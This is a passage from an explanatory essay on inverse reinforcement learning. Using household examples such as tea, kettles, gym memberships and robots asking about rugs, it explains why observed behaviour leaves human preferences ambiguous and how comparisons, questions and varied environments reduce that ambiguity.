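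Contributors may also be teaching, since many know that a robot will learn from them. Some will slow down or hold objects up to the camera, while others will just wash the dishes. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that a learner that can't tell the two groups apart should treat everyone as just doing the task, although neither their proof nor their data covers people who are acting mainly for pay.

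### Do people act on their real values when others are watching?

So far, the private value in the formula has stood for what a person really wants. But people are often tired, tempted or forgetful when alone, and an audience can remind them of their own standards. Someone who eats three biscuits alone and one with friends may think that one is the right number. If so, a robot that learned only from what they do alone would serve them more than they think is right.

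Herath and colleagues mention a mechanism that could support this view. A camera can make people aware of themselves, so that they compare their behaviour with a standard. They say this standard may be internal or social, and the difference matters. A nurse who cleans her hands in front of an auditor may be living up to her own standard, but a man who puts his knitting away when colleagues visit may be giving in to theirs, and film of the visit would not show something he loves.

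The calculation with two audiences estimates how much a person's behaviour changes when others are present, but not whether the person approves of the change. It also treats every occasion as a choice. If the staff in São Paulo often failed to clean their hands because they forgot, the −0.39 does not represent a preference, and the observers may have helped them do what they already wanted to do.

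What people do about their own lapses is better evidence of their objectives. Someone who asks a friend to hide the biscuits probably endorses eating fewer. At the Canadian hospital network where Srigley and colleagues worked, front-line staff developed their own reminders to clean their hands, including posters, pledges and holding one another to account. Michael Gardam, the study's senior author, had introduced the programme that encouraged this, so the idea was not entirely theirs. Still, staff who only wanted to satisfy an auditor would have had little reason to make posters for the hours when no auditor was there.

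## Would perfect and endless observation be enough?

Most of the difficulties so far come from what recordings leave out or what the learner doesn't know. Suppose we remove them all. Cameras and microphones cover the whole kitchen, nobody deletes a clip, and the person behaves as they would alone. The learner knows what each action does, how strongly the person discounts the future, and how their wants turn into choices. It also has enough recordings to work out the person's policy, which is the exact probability of every action in every state. It lacks only the reward function.

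### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Even if the person always takes a best available action, the learner still knows very little. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward function that gives every step the same number fits any behavior, because no action is then better than any other. Someone who makes tea every morning for a century might therefore have no preference for making it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another such reward function, which assigns a positive number to whatever the person does in each state and zero to everything else.

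Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour, the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researchers, and the person's behaviour doesn't support it.

People's mistakes reveal more about their preferences than perfect choices would. A Boltzmann-rational person who valued all options equally would choose each one equally often. If someone has tea on 90 mornings out of 100, coffee on 8 and water on 2, and β = 1, then tea is worth 2.4 more to them than coffee, and coffee 1.4 more than water. A perfect chooser with the same tastes would have tea every morning, so the learner would never find out whether they prefer coffee or water.

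### Moving the reward from the tea to the kettle

Even a person's mistakes don't fully reveal their objectives. Suppose a kitchen has three states: the kettle is off, the kettle is on, or the tea is made. A person can leave the kettle off or switch it on. Once it is on, they can make the tea or let the kettle stand. They get a reward of 1 for making the tea and 0 for any other step, and their discount factor is 0.9.

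In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change such a reward function without changing the best behaviour, called potential shaping. We choose a number Φ for each state, its potential, which must be 0 for any state where the activity ends. The new reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If we set the potential to 1 for kettle-on and 0 for the other two states, we get the right-hand column of this table.

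| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the kettle off | 0 | 0 |
| Switch the kettle on | 0 | 0.9 |
| Let the kettle stand | 0 | −0.1 |
| Make the tea | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted total from the start | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The original rewards describe someone who wants tea, while the shaped rewards describe someone who enjoys switching kettles on, slightly dislikes letting them stand and gets nothing from tea. Both lose exactly 0.1 by letting the kettle stand for one step before making the tea, and 0.09 by waiting a step before switching it on. The Boltzmann rule depends only on these losses, so with β = 10 each of them makes the tea at once 73% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that the choice probabilities match for any potential. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the differences between actions stay the same.

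Nie and colleagues relied on this cancellation when they added a progress score to a robot's reward, because it kept a faulty score from changing the robot's goal. But the same cancellation means that a learner watching someone make tea can't tell whether the person wants the tea or the steps that lead to it. A longer clip could help separate means from ends in the milk and cereal example, but here the learner already has every possible clip.

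### What each kind of behaviour determines

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much of a reward function remains undetermined under three common models of choice: perfect, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy. In the maximum-entropy model, a person values varied behaviour as well as reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this may describe people who avoid plans that one mistake would ruin, such as a slightly faster train journey with several connections.

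| What the learner knows | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every action that a perfect chooser would accept in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The exact policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| The exact policy of a maximum-entropy person | The same as for a Boltzmann-rational person |
| Endless recordings of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person | The same, plus the rewards for steps they can never reach |

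Endless recordings of a perfect chooser leave much more open, since such a person never enters most states.

Moving reward between the possible results of an action can leave behavior unchanged. Suppose three people each spill on one pour in ten and have only one way to pour. The first values a clean pour at 10 and a spill at 0, the second values both at 9, and the third values a clean pour at 8 and a spill at 18. Pouring is worth 9 on average to each of them, so they pour equally often, although the second doesn't mind spills and the third prefers them.

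This ambiguity does no harm for a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, under those conditions, any reward function that fits the person's behaviour ranks every policy in the same order as the true one. If a person always chooses optimally, their behaviour is enough to reproduce the best policy, but in almost every environment it doesn't determine how the remaining policies rank. That ranking matters for a household robot that has to act when the first choice isn't available.

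### A machine that skips the kettle

Now somebody installs a machine that goes straight from kettle-off to tea. The person could not take this step in any recording, so the recordings don't limit the reward a learner can give it. A learner that gives it a reward of 1 will use the machine, since 1 is more than 0.9, while a learner that gives it 0 will keep using the kettle.

This disagreement arises because the learner itself has to supply the machine's reward. Potential shaping alone would not cause it. If we added the machine to the original rewards with a value of 1, shaping would leave that 1 unchanged, because the potentials of kettle-off and tea are both 0. Both columns of the table would then favour the machine. Most of us would supply 1 because we believe people care more about tea than about kettles, but we believed that before we saw any recordings.

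Changing the odds of an outcome has the same effect as introducing a new machine. For example, a robot with an unsteady gripper might take over the pouring and spill half the time.

| Reward for a clean pour | Reward for a spill | Average for the person | Average for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| 36.25 | −236.25 | 9 | −100 |

Every row fits the person's behaviour perfectly, but some rows imply that the robot should pour and others that it shouldn't. We could add another row that fits equally well, with any number in the last column. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if an action's outcomes have different odds in the new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward. They conclude that a very wide range of data is too ambiguous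 to guarantee that a learned reward will work in a new environment.

The theorem concerns what the data rule out, so it doesn't show that learners will usually fail. The bottom row describes a very odd tea drinker, and a learner with a mild preference for moderate numbers would never pick it. But that preference wouldn't help the learner choose between the first two rows, which describe someone who hates spills and someone who doesn't mind them.

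### Two degrees of patience, or two kitchens

Cao and colleagues explain the remaining ambiguity by counting. Suppose a kitchen has 100 states with five possible actions in each, so the learner has to find 500 rewards. The five probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only four of them are independent, and the person's behaviour supplies 400 numbers. This leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. For a maximum-entropy person, they show that these are the values of the states:

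$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $f$ is the reward for an action, π the person's policy, $T$ the transition probabilities, and λ how much the person gains from varied behaviour. The values $v$ can be any numbers, and for each choice exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour. The learner can tell how much the person likes an action overall, but not how much of that comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads.

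Observing people who differ in patience can distinguish the two objectives. Suppose a person can either make tea or drink a glass of water worth 0.6, and always chooses the better option. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tea lover and the kettle lover both switch the kettle on, because doing so is worth 0.9 to each of them. With a discount factor of 0.5, tea is worth only 0.5 to the tea lover, who drinks the water instead. The kettle lover still gets 0.9 immediately, so they switch the kettle on.

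Observing the tea lover and the kettle lover in a different kitchen can also distinguish them. If the switch is dead, pressing it never leads to tea, so the tea lover has no reason to press it. If the kettle lover's 0.9 is a reward for the action of pressing, they will keep pressing it.

Cao and colleagues prove this formally. Suppose a learner observes two maximum-entropy agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors, or that act in environments with different transition probabilities. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both agents, apart from a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change behaviour in the never-ending tasks they study.

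"Different enough" means that no change to the state values that explains the first agent can be matched by a change that explains the second, unless the change is the same for every state. In the kitchen with 100 states, this condition amounts to 500 equations in 200 unknowns, so it will usually hold if the actions have varied effects. But if the two kitchens barely differ, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

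The requirement that both agents have the same reward function is harder to meet. A patient person and an impatient one may not like tea equally, and nobody can check this without already knowing what they like. The assumption is easier to justify for one person observed in two kitchens, and an experimenter could choose the kitchens for this purpose.

The theorem also assumes that the reward depends on the action alone. Skalse and colleagues let it depend on the result as well. Under their definition, pressing a switch that does nothing is a new kind of step with an unknown reward, so the dead kettle no longer lets us tell the two people apart. Observing any number of kitchens with the same discount factor then cannot rule out potential shaping. This is harmless in all of those kitchens, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best.

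### When nobody knows how the person chooses

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the person's wants turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between wants and actions a planner, which includes all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The learner knows exactly what the person does and has to split that behavior into a planner and a reward function.

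Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. For example, at least five accounts fit the behaviour of someone who recently moved house and opens the wrong cupboard every morning before finding the tea.

| Account | What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Tea, soon | Fairly well, but they forget that the tea has moved |
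| Indifferent | Nothing | They follow a fixed routine whatever they want |
| Greedy | To do exactly what they are doing, including opening the wrong cupboard | Perfectly, one step at a time |
| Contrary | To avoid everything they do | They always take the worst action |
| Reversed | To go without tea, or at least to delay it | Like the sensible person, but aiming at the opposite of what they want |

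Watching the person in more kitchens doesn't separate the sensible account from the reversed one. If $p$ is the sensible planner and $R$ the sensible reward, the reversed account applies the opposite planner to the opposite reward, and the two minus signs cancel everywhere:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A robot that acts on the wrong account could do a great deal of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If nothing limits what the person might want, then whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose. For example, suppose the robot has to serve either tea or coffee, and the person loves one and hates the other. If it serves tea, it may be serving the drink the person hates. If it tosses a coin, it loses half as much on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller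 loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the reversed account, however complicated that account seems. Their result applies when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the person does is a million characters long. Adding a line that applies the planner to the reward turns any account of their wants and choices into such a program, so no account can be much shorter than a million characters. The greedy account comes very close to this limit because it needs only the program for the behaviour, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever that program does, and a rule to take the action with the highest reward now. The indifferent and contrary accounts are about as short. The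 reversed account is longer than the sensible one by only two minus signs.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express these few operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Small differences in length could also matter more than the argument suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so if the minus signs added ten bits, the sensible account would initially be about a thousand times more probable than the reversed one. But the language would determine how large this advantage is and even which account has it.

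They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer than the greedy one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their other argument is that thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple rule. This is weaker, since people haven't had complete records of anyone's behaviour to work from. The problem with the reversed account doesn't depend on the sensible account being longer than the greedy one.

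### Assumptions that people share

If behaviour and simplicity are not enough, it is puzzling that people understand each other. When someone walks into a glass door, for example, people who see it agree that the person didn't notice the door. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. Since people's judgements often match, they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone.

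The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. It says that people choose better options more often, which excludes the reversed account. Every calculation in the earlier sections used it to decide whether lifting the kettle early was evidence for or against a wish for quiet. The observers in Baker and colleagues' mazes must have made a similar assumption when they took an alien's movement towards a goal as evidence that it wanted to get there.

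This reply works for the tea, because hardly anyone doubts that a person who makes tea every day wants it. It helps less where people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles in which people disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's assumptions also differ about whether a third biscuit is a lapse or a preference, so a learner's answer will reflect the assumptions of whoever built the learner.

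A system might learn the reward function separately from the model of how people make choices. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in 2019 but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

### Models of choice that are slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask how much a small error in the model matters. To answer this, they need a measure of the distance between two reward functions, and comparing the numbers directly is misleading. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for tea are almost equal but favour opposite behaviour, while the original and shaped rewards for the kettle look quite different but favour the same behaviour. Before measuring the distance, Skalse and Abate cancel out any shaping and any movement of reward between results, and put both reward functions on the same scale. They prove that when this distance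 is small, little is lost by pursuing one reward function in place of the other.

By this measure, the usual models of choice are robust to some errors but highly sensitive to others. Even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

An error in the assumed discount factor distorts inferred values more the longer the delay. Suppose someone chooses toast now, worth 1, as often as bread that takes 50 steps to bake. If their discount factor is 0.95, the bread must be worth about 13 to them, but a learner that assumes 0.99 will infer that it is worth about 1.65. If a fresh loaf and a pastry worth 2 were both ready now, a robot using this estimate would bring the pastry, even though the person would prefer the loaf.

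The pancake clips led to the other kind of error. A learner assumed that tossing always worked, so it incorrectly estimated how much the cooks liked tossing.

These results describe how large an error can be, but typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate mention 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues used more realistic models of human bias. Wrong models again led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved, which is a reason to keep improving them.

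### People who change their minds as time passes

One known mistake in the usual models is the fixed discount factor, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion with each step of delay. Many experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a person's preferences can reverse as a reward approaches.

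*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit of having exercised 30, and going home 0. With $k = 1$, which divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + t$, buying the membership and using it is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from the start, so the person buys it. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

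What the person does also depends on whether they foresee going home instead of exercising. Someone who foresees this won't buy the membership, and someone who sticks to plans will buy it and exercise. If a person buys a membership and never uses it, a learner that wrongly assumed a fixed discount factor would have to conclude that they enjoy paying.

The learner may be unable to recover the person's goal even if it knows all this. Suppose it knows that the person discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee the change. These two sets of rewards then produce the same behaviour:

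| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once they have the membership | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan, seen from the start | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Going home is worth 0 to both people at either point, so they face the same values at every choice and will behave identically, even if they make Boltzmann-rational mistakes. When people have a fixed discount factor, their behaviour in one environment at least determines the best plan for that environment. Skalse and Abate prove that this is generally not true for people who discount in any other way. A robot that helped the first person carry out the plan they made at the start would drive them to the gym. The same help would annoy the second person,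 and the robot could not tell the two apart from years of footage from this gym.

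## What further evidence settles what a recording leaves open?

Footage from one gym cannot distinguish a person who wants to be fit from one who likes having a membership, but a free class could. Suppose anyone can book the class one step ahead, and nobody values booking for its own sake. With the same rewards and hyperbolic discounting, booking and attending looks worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the person who wants to be fit and −1/2 to the person who likes having a membership, so only the first will book. A learner that only watches has to wait for such an offer, while an experimenter can arrange one and a household robot can ask the person.

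### Choosing the situations

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different situations can be enough to settle what a recording leaves open. Amin and Singh worked out how to choose the situations. In their model, a person gets a fixed reward for being in each state. An experimenter builds an environment, sees what the person does in it, and then builds another.

The experimenter first looks for the best state. Each environment offers choices between pairs of states, and the experimenter drops the rejected state from each pair, leaving one of 100 candidates after seven environments. The same procedure finds the worst state.

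The experimenter then measures every other state against those two. Suppose tea is the best state, worth 1, having nothing is the worst, worth 0, and coffee is worth 0.6. The person can have coffee for certain or use a machine that makes tea with probability $p$ and otherwise makes nothing. At $p = 0.5$ they take the coffee, so it is worth at least 0.5. At $p = 0.75$ they use the machine, so coffee is worth at most 0.75. Each choice halves the range, and ten choices narrow it to about 0.001. One environment can include a separate gamble for every state, so the experimenter needs about 24 environments in all for 100 states and about 30 for 1,000.

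This recovers the reward function up to a choice of units, which doesn't affect behaviour. But it makes strong assumptions. The person must always choose the best option, and the experimenter must see their full policy and be able to make any action lead to any state with any probability. The result also depends partly on giving each state a single reward. The kettle lover got 0.9 for switching the kettle on and −0.1 for leaving it alone, although both steps end with the kettle on, so the model rules out such a person by assumption.

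Amin and Singh also tried a more limited experimenter, who could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. An agent heading for the 10-point square might pass through a 1-point square because that square is rewarding or only because it is on the way, and a well-placed wall can show which. Their algorithm picks the maze that would rule out the most reward functions even if the agent behaved in the least informative way.

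After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had a largest error of 0.97, about the size of a small prize. With only one maze, even the best of many attempts was wrong by more than 5. However, few families would let an experimenter rebuild their kitchen 25 times, and real people would make mistakes in each version.

### Learning only from surprises

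A household robot can't usually choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person brings the same general preferences to every task, such as a dislike of noise, and that each task adds a goal the robot knows. The robot proposes what to do. If its proposal is worse than what the person would have done by more than a tolerance, ε, the person demonstrates their own choice.

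Suppose the robot knows only that the person's penalty for noise is between 0 and 1, so it assumes 0.5. The true penalty is 0.2. Using a noisy blender would save time worth 0.4, but the robot leaves it in the cupboard, so the person loses 0.2. The person tolerates losses of up to 0.05, so they correct the robot, which discards every value above 0.5 and now assumes 0.25. The next day, using the blender would save time worth 0.22. The robot leaves it in the cupboard again, but the person loses only 0.02 and does not correct it.

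With several preferences, the robot keeps a region of candidate reward functions, acts on the one at the centre, and cuts the region through the centre after each surprise. If there are $d$ preferences, each with a weight between −1 and 1, and suitably scaled tasks, the number of surprises is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 101 surprises for three preferences and 1,064 for ten, however many tasks the robot does. Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks will lead to a number of surprises proportional to the number of preferences, whatever method the robot uses.

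The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but doesn't ensure that the robot learns the reward function. If every task is the same, the robot can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. A scorched pan and a kitchen fire also count as one mistake each. The limit covers only mistakes the person notices. Amin and colleagues argue that a mistake nobody notices shouldn't count as one, but an owner may find out only months later that the robot has been scratching the pans.

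In their method, a person who can show only a single run of actions starts from the moment the robot went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach that point. The same practice would improve ordinary recordings.

### Treating every answer as a choice

Asking people is usually easier than rebuilding a kitchen. Jeon and colleagues treat answers to questions, corrections and demonstrations all as choices from a set of options. They add a function ψ to the Boltzmann formula that translates each choice into the behaviour it stands for, so $r(c)$ becomes $r(\psi(c))$. The table gives the options and the translation for five kinds of evidence.

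| Evidence | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | What they did |
| Comparison | Two clips | The clip they picked |
| Correction | Every possible push on the robot's arm | The robot's path after the push |
| Off switch | Stop the robot or let it continue | The robot stopping there or finishing |
| Statement | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |

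In the kettle example, "wants quiet" and "wants green tea" were still equally probable after ten thousand mornings. Now suppose the learner shows the person two clips, one of a silent kettle that boils the water fully and one of a noisy kettle that stops at 80°C. Someone who wants quiet values the silent kettle at 1 and the noisy one at 0, and someone who wants green tea values them the other way round. With β = 1, if the person chooses the silent kettle, the probability of "wants quiet" rises from 50% to 73%. Three such choices, if independent, raise it to 95%.

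The comparison works because it separates two features that always went together in this kitchen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) generalizes this point. A demonstration shows only that one path beats others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two paths, so comparisons can leave strictly less ambiguity about the objective.

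The person answering can compare clips of other people. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers asking someone which of two other agents behaves better. A learner could use this to find out about that person's preferences from existing video, without working out what the people in the video wanted. For example, it could show someone how two strangers clear a table and ask which stranger they would rather have in their own kitchen.

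A statement of purpose seems to be the most direct evidence of an objective, but a learner can lose information by translating the statement only into behaviour on the recorded mornings. "I do it so the baby can sleep" and "I'm making green tea" both fit every recorded morning, so the learner would treat them as the same statement. To tell them apart, it also has to consider mornings when the baby is away.

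### Do comparisons improve on demonstrations?

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) tested learning from demonstrations, from comparisons and from a mixture of the two on four simulated tasks. To keep the amount of feedback similar, the mixture had half as many demonstrations and half as many comparisons as the versions that used only one kind. The table shows the average true reward over 16 runs.

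| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 |
| Walking beside a cliff | −252 | 580 | 670 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −163 | −34 | −140 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 |

The mixture beat comparisons alone on all four tasks but beat demonstrations alone on only two, by margins that could be due to chance. Brown and colleagues also excluded some very poor runs from the cliff results, including three of the 16 that used only demonstrations. A program that knew the true reward generated all the feedback, so the demonstrations were better than most people could give. Comparisons should help more when the demonstrations leave out something important.

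### Asking about what varied

A robot could work out from the demonstrations what it needs to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The cup is always upright, but its distance from the laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. Their model gives each feature $i$ its own attention level:

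$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ measures the feature along the path τ, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much they attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ predicts the same demonstrations. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them, names one, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

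Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved slightly on average, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without naming a feature (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned so far (−0.016).

A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about features the demonstrations neglected, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant don't matter. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative. In simulation, five of these comparisons led to 13.0% more reward than five chosen by a standard method. Both methods started from the same ten demonstrations,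 so the gain came from asking better questions.

Comparisons were also less physically demanding. On a workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand of making comparisons at 3.8, while a separate group rated that of moving the robot's arm by hand at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was smaller and could be due to chance.

But naming a feature directs attention, as CIVIL's markers do, and people who attend only to the laptop reveal little about how much it matters compared with the other features. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all of them. In simulation, when only one feature was neglected, the benefit of naming it peaked after a few questions and then declined.

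This approach would also miss habits. If someone always taps a spoon twice, the robot would see almost no variation, treat the taps as well learned, and have no reason to ask about them. In both studies, the researchers told participants what to care about, so the results show that questions help people convey an objective, but not that the answers reveal people's own objectives.

### Acting before the answer is known

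A robot often has to act while several objectives still fit the evidence. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses this uncertainty when the evidence is a written instruction. It treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence of how they wanted the robot to behave in the places they had in mind. If the engineer tested the robot only in homes without rugs, "take the shortest route" worked equally well whether or not they cared about rugs, so the instruction is no evidence either way. A robot that meets a rug should therefore keep open the possibility that the engineer cares about it.

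Suppose the robot must carry laundry past a rug in an empty hall, and footage shows the owner always walking round it. The owner may want nobody on the rug, or may have gone round for the view from a window that has since been boarded up. The robot assigns the two explanations equal probability. Crossing the rug gains 2 points for the time saved but loses 20 if the owner minds. Asking the owner loses 0.5.

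| What the robot does | Owner minds | Owner doesn't mind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the rug | −20 | 2 | −9 |
| Goes round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then does what the owner wants | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The robot should ask. With these numbers, asking is best whenever the probability that the owner minds is between 2.5% and 75%. Above that range, the robot should go round without asking. If nobody is at home to ask, it should cross only if the probability is below 9%. A robot that kept only the more likely explanation would cross even at a 40% chance that the owner minded, and would lose 6.8 on average.

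An assistance game extends this by making the person a participant who can help the robot learn. Both work towards the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. An owner who sees the robot heading for the rug can call out, so their silence is strong evidence that they don't mind. It isn't evidence if they are in the garden and can't see the robot. Amin and colleagues point out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early version of this idea from 2016, considers only one environment, so even a helpful person may leave some of the reward undetermined.

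### When answers mislead

The calculation assumed an honest answer. If an owner who minds the robot crossing would still say "Oh, go ahead" one time in ten, out of politeness, there is a 1 in 11 chance that an owner who says it minds. Crossing is then worth exactly 0 on average, the same as going round, so the question isn't worth asking. Asking again would average out careless answers but not politeness, because a polite person will probably give the same answer. People may also describe the person they would like to be, because they know someone is listening.

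People may not know the answer either. Someone who has always tapped the spoon can easily come up with a reason when asked, and the robot can't distinguish a remembered reason from an invented one.

A robot also cannot ask about everything. Thirty features of a kitchen form 435 pairs, and Merker and colleagues warn that asking about too many features makes people's answers worse. *CRED* (2026), which designs scenes as well as choosing comparisons, asked participants only six questions per task. A robot's questions are also limited to features that somebody has listed or that it has learned to recognise, so it may never ask about the click of the kettle.

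Some of this evidence turns up in ordinary life without extra effort, if somebody recognises the right moment to look for it. The table gives an easy test for each of four common ambiguities.

| Ambiguity | Example | Cheapest observation | How it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means or end | A father takes out the milk | A morning when his daughter is away | He leaves the milk in the fridge if it was only for her |
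| Habit or goal | Two taps of a spoon | Tea in a soft paper cup, where tapping does little | Someone with a habit taps anyway, while someone who wants a dry spoon finds another way |
| Rule or taste | Catching crumbs in the hand | One question to somebody else in the house | A housemate would know about a rule |
| Private or public | Wiping the counter | The counter after an evening alone, with no camera | It is clean if the person wants it clean for themselves |
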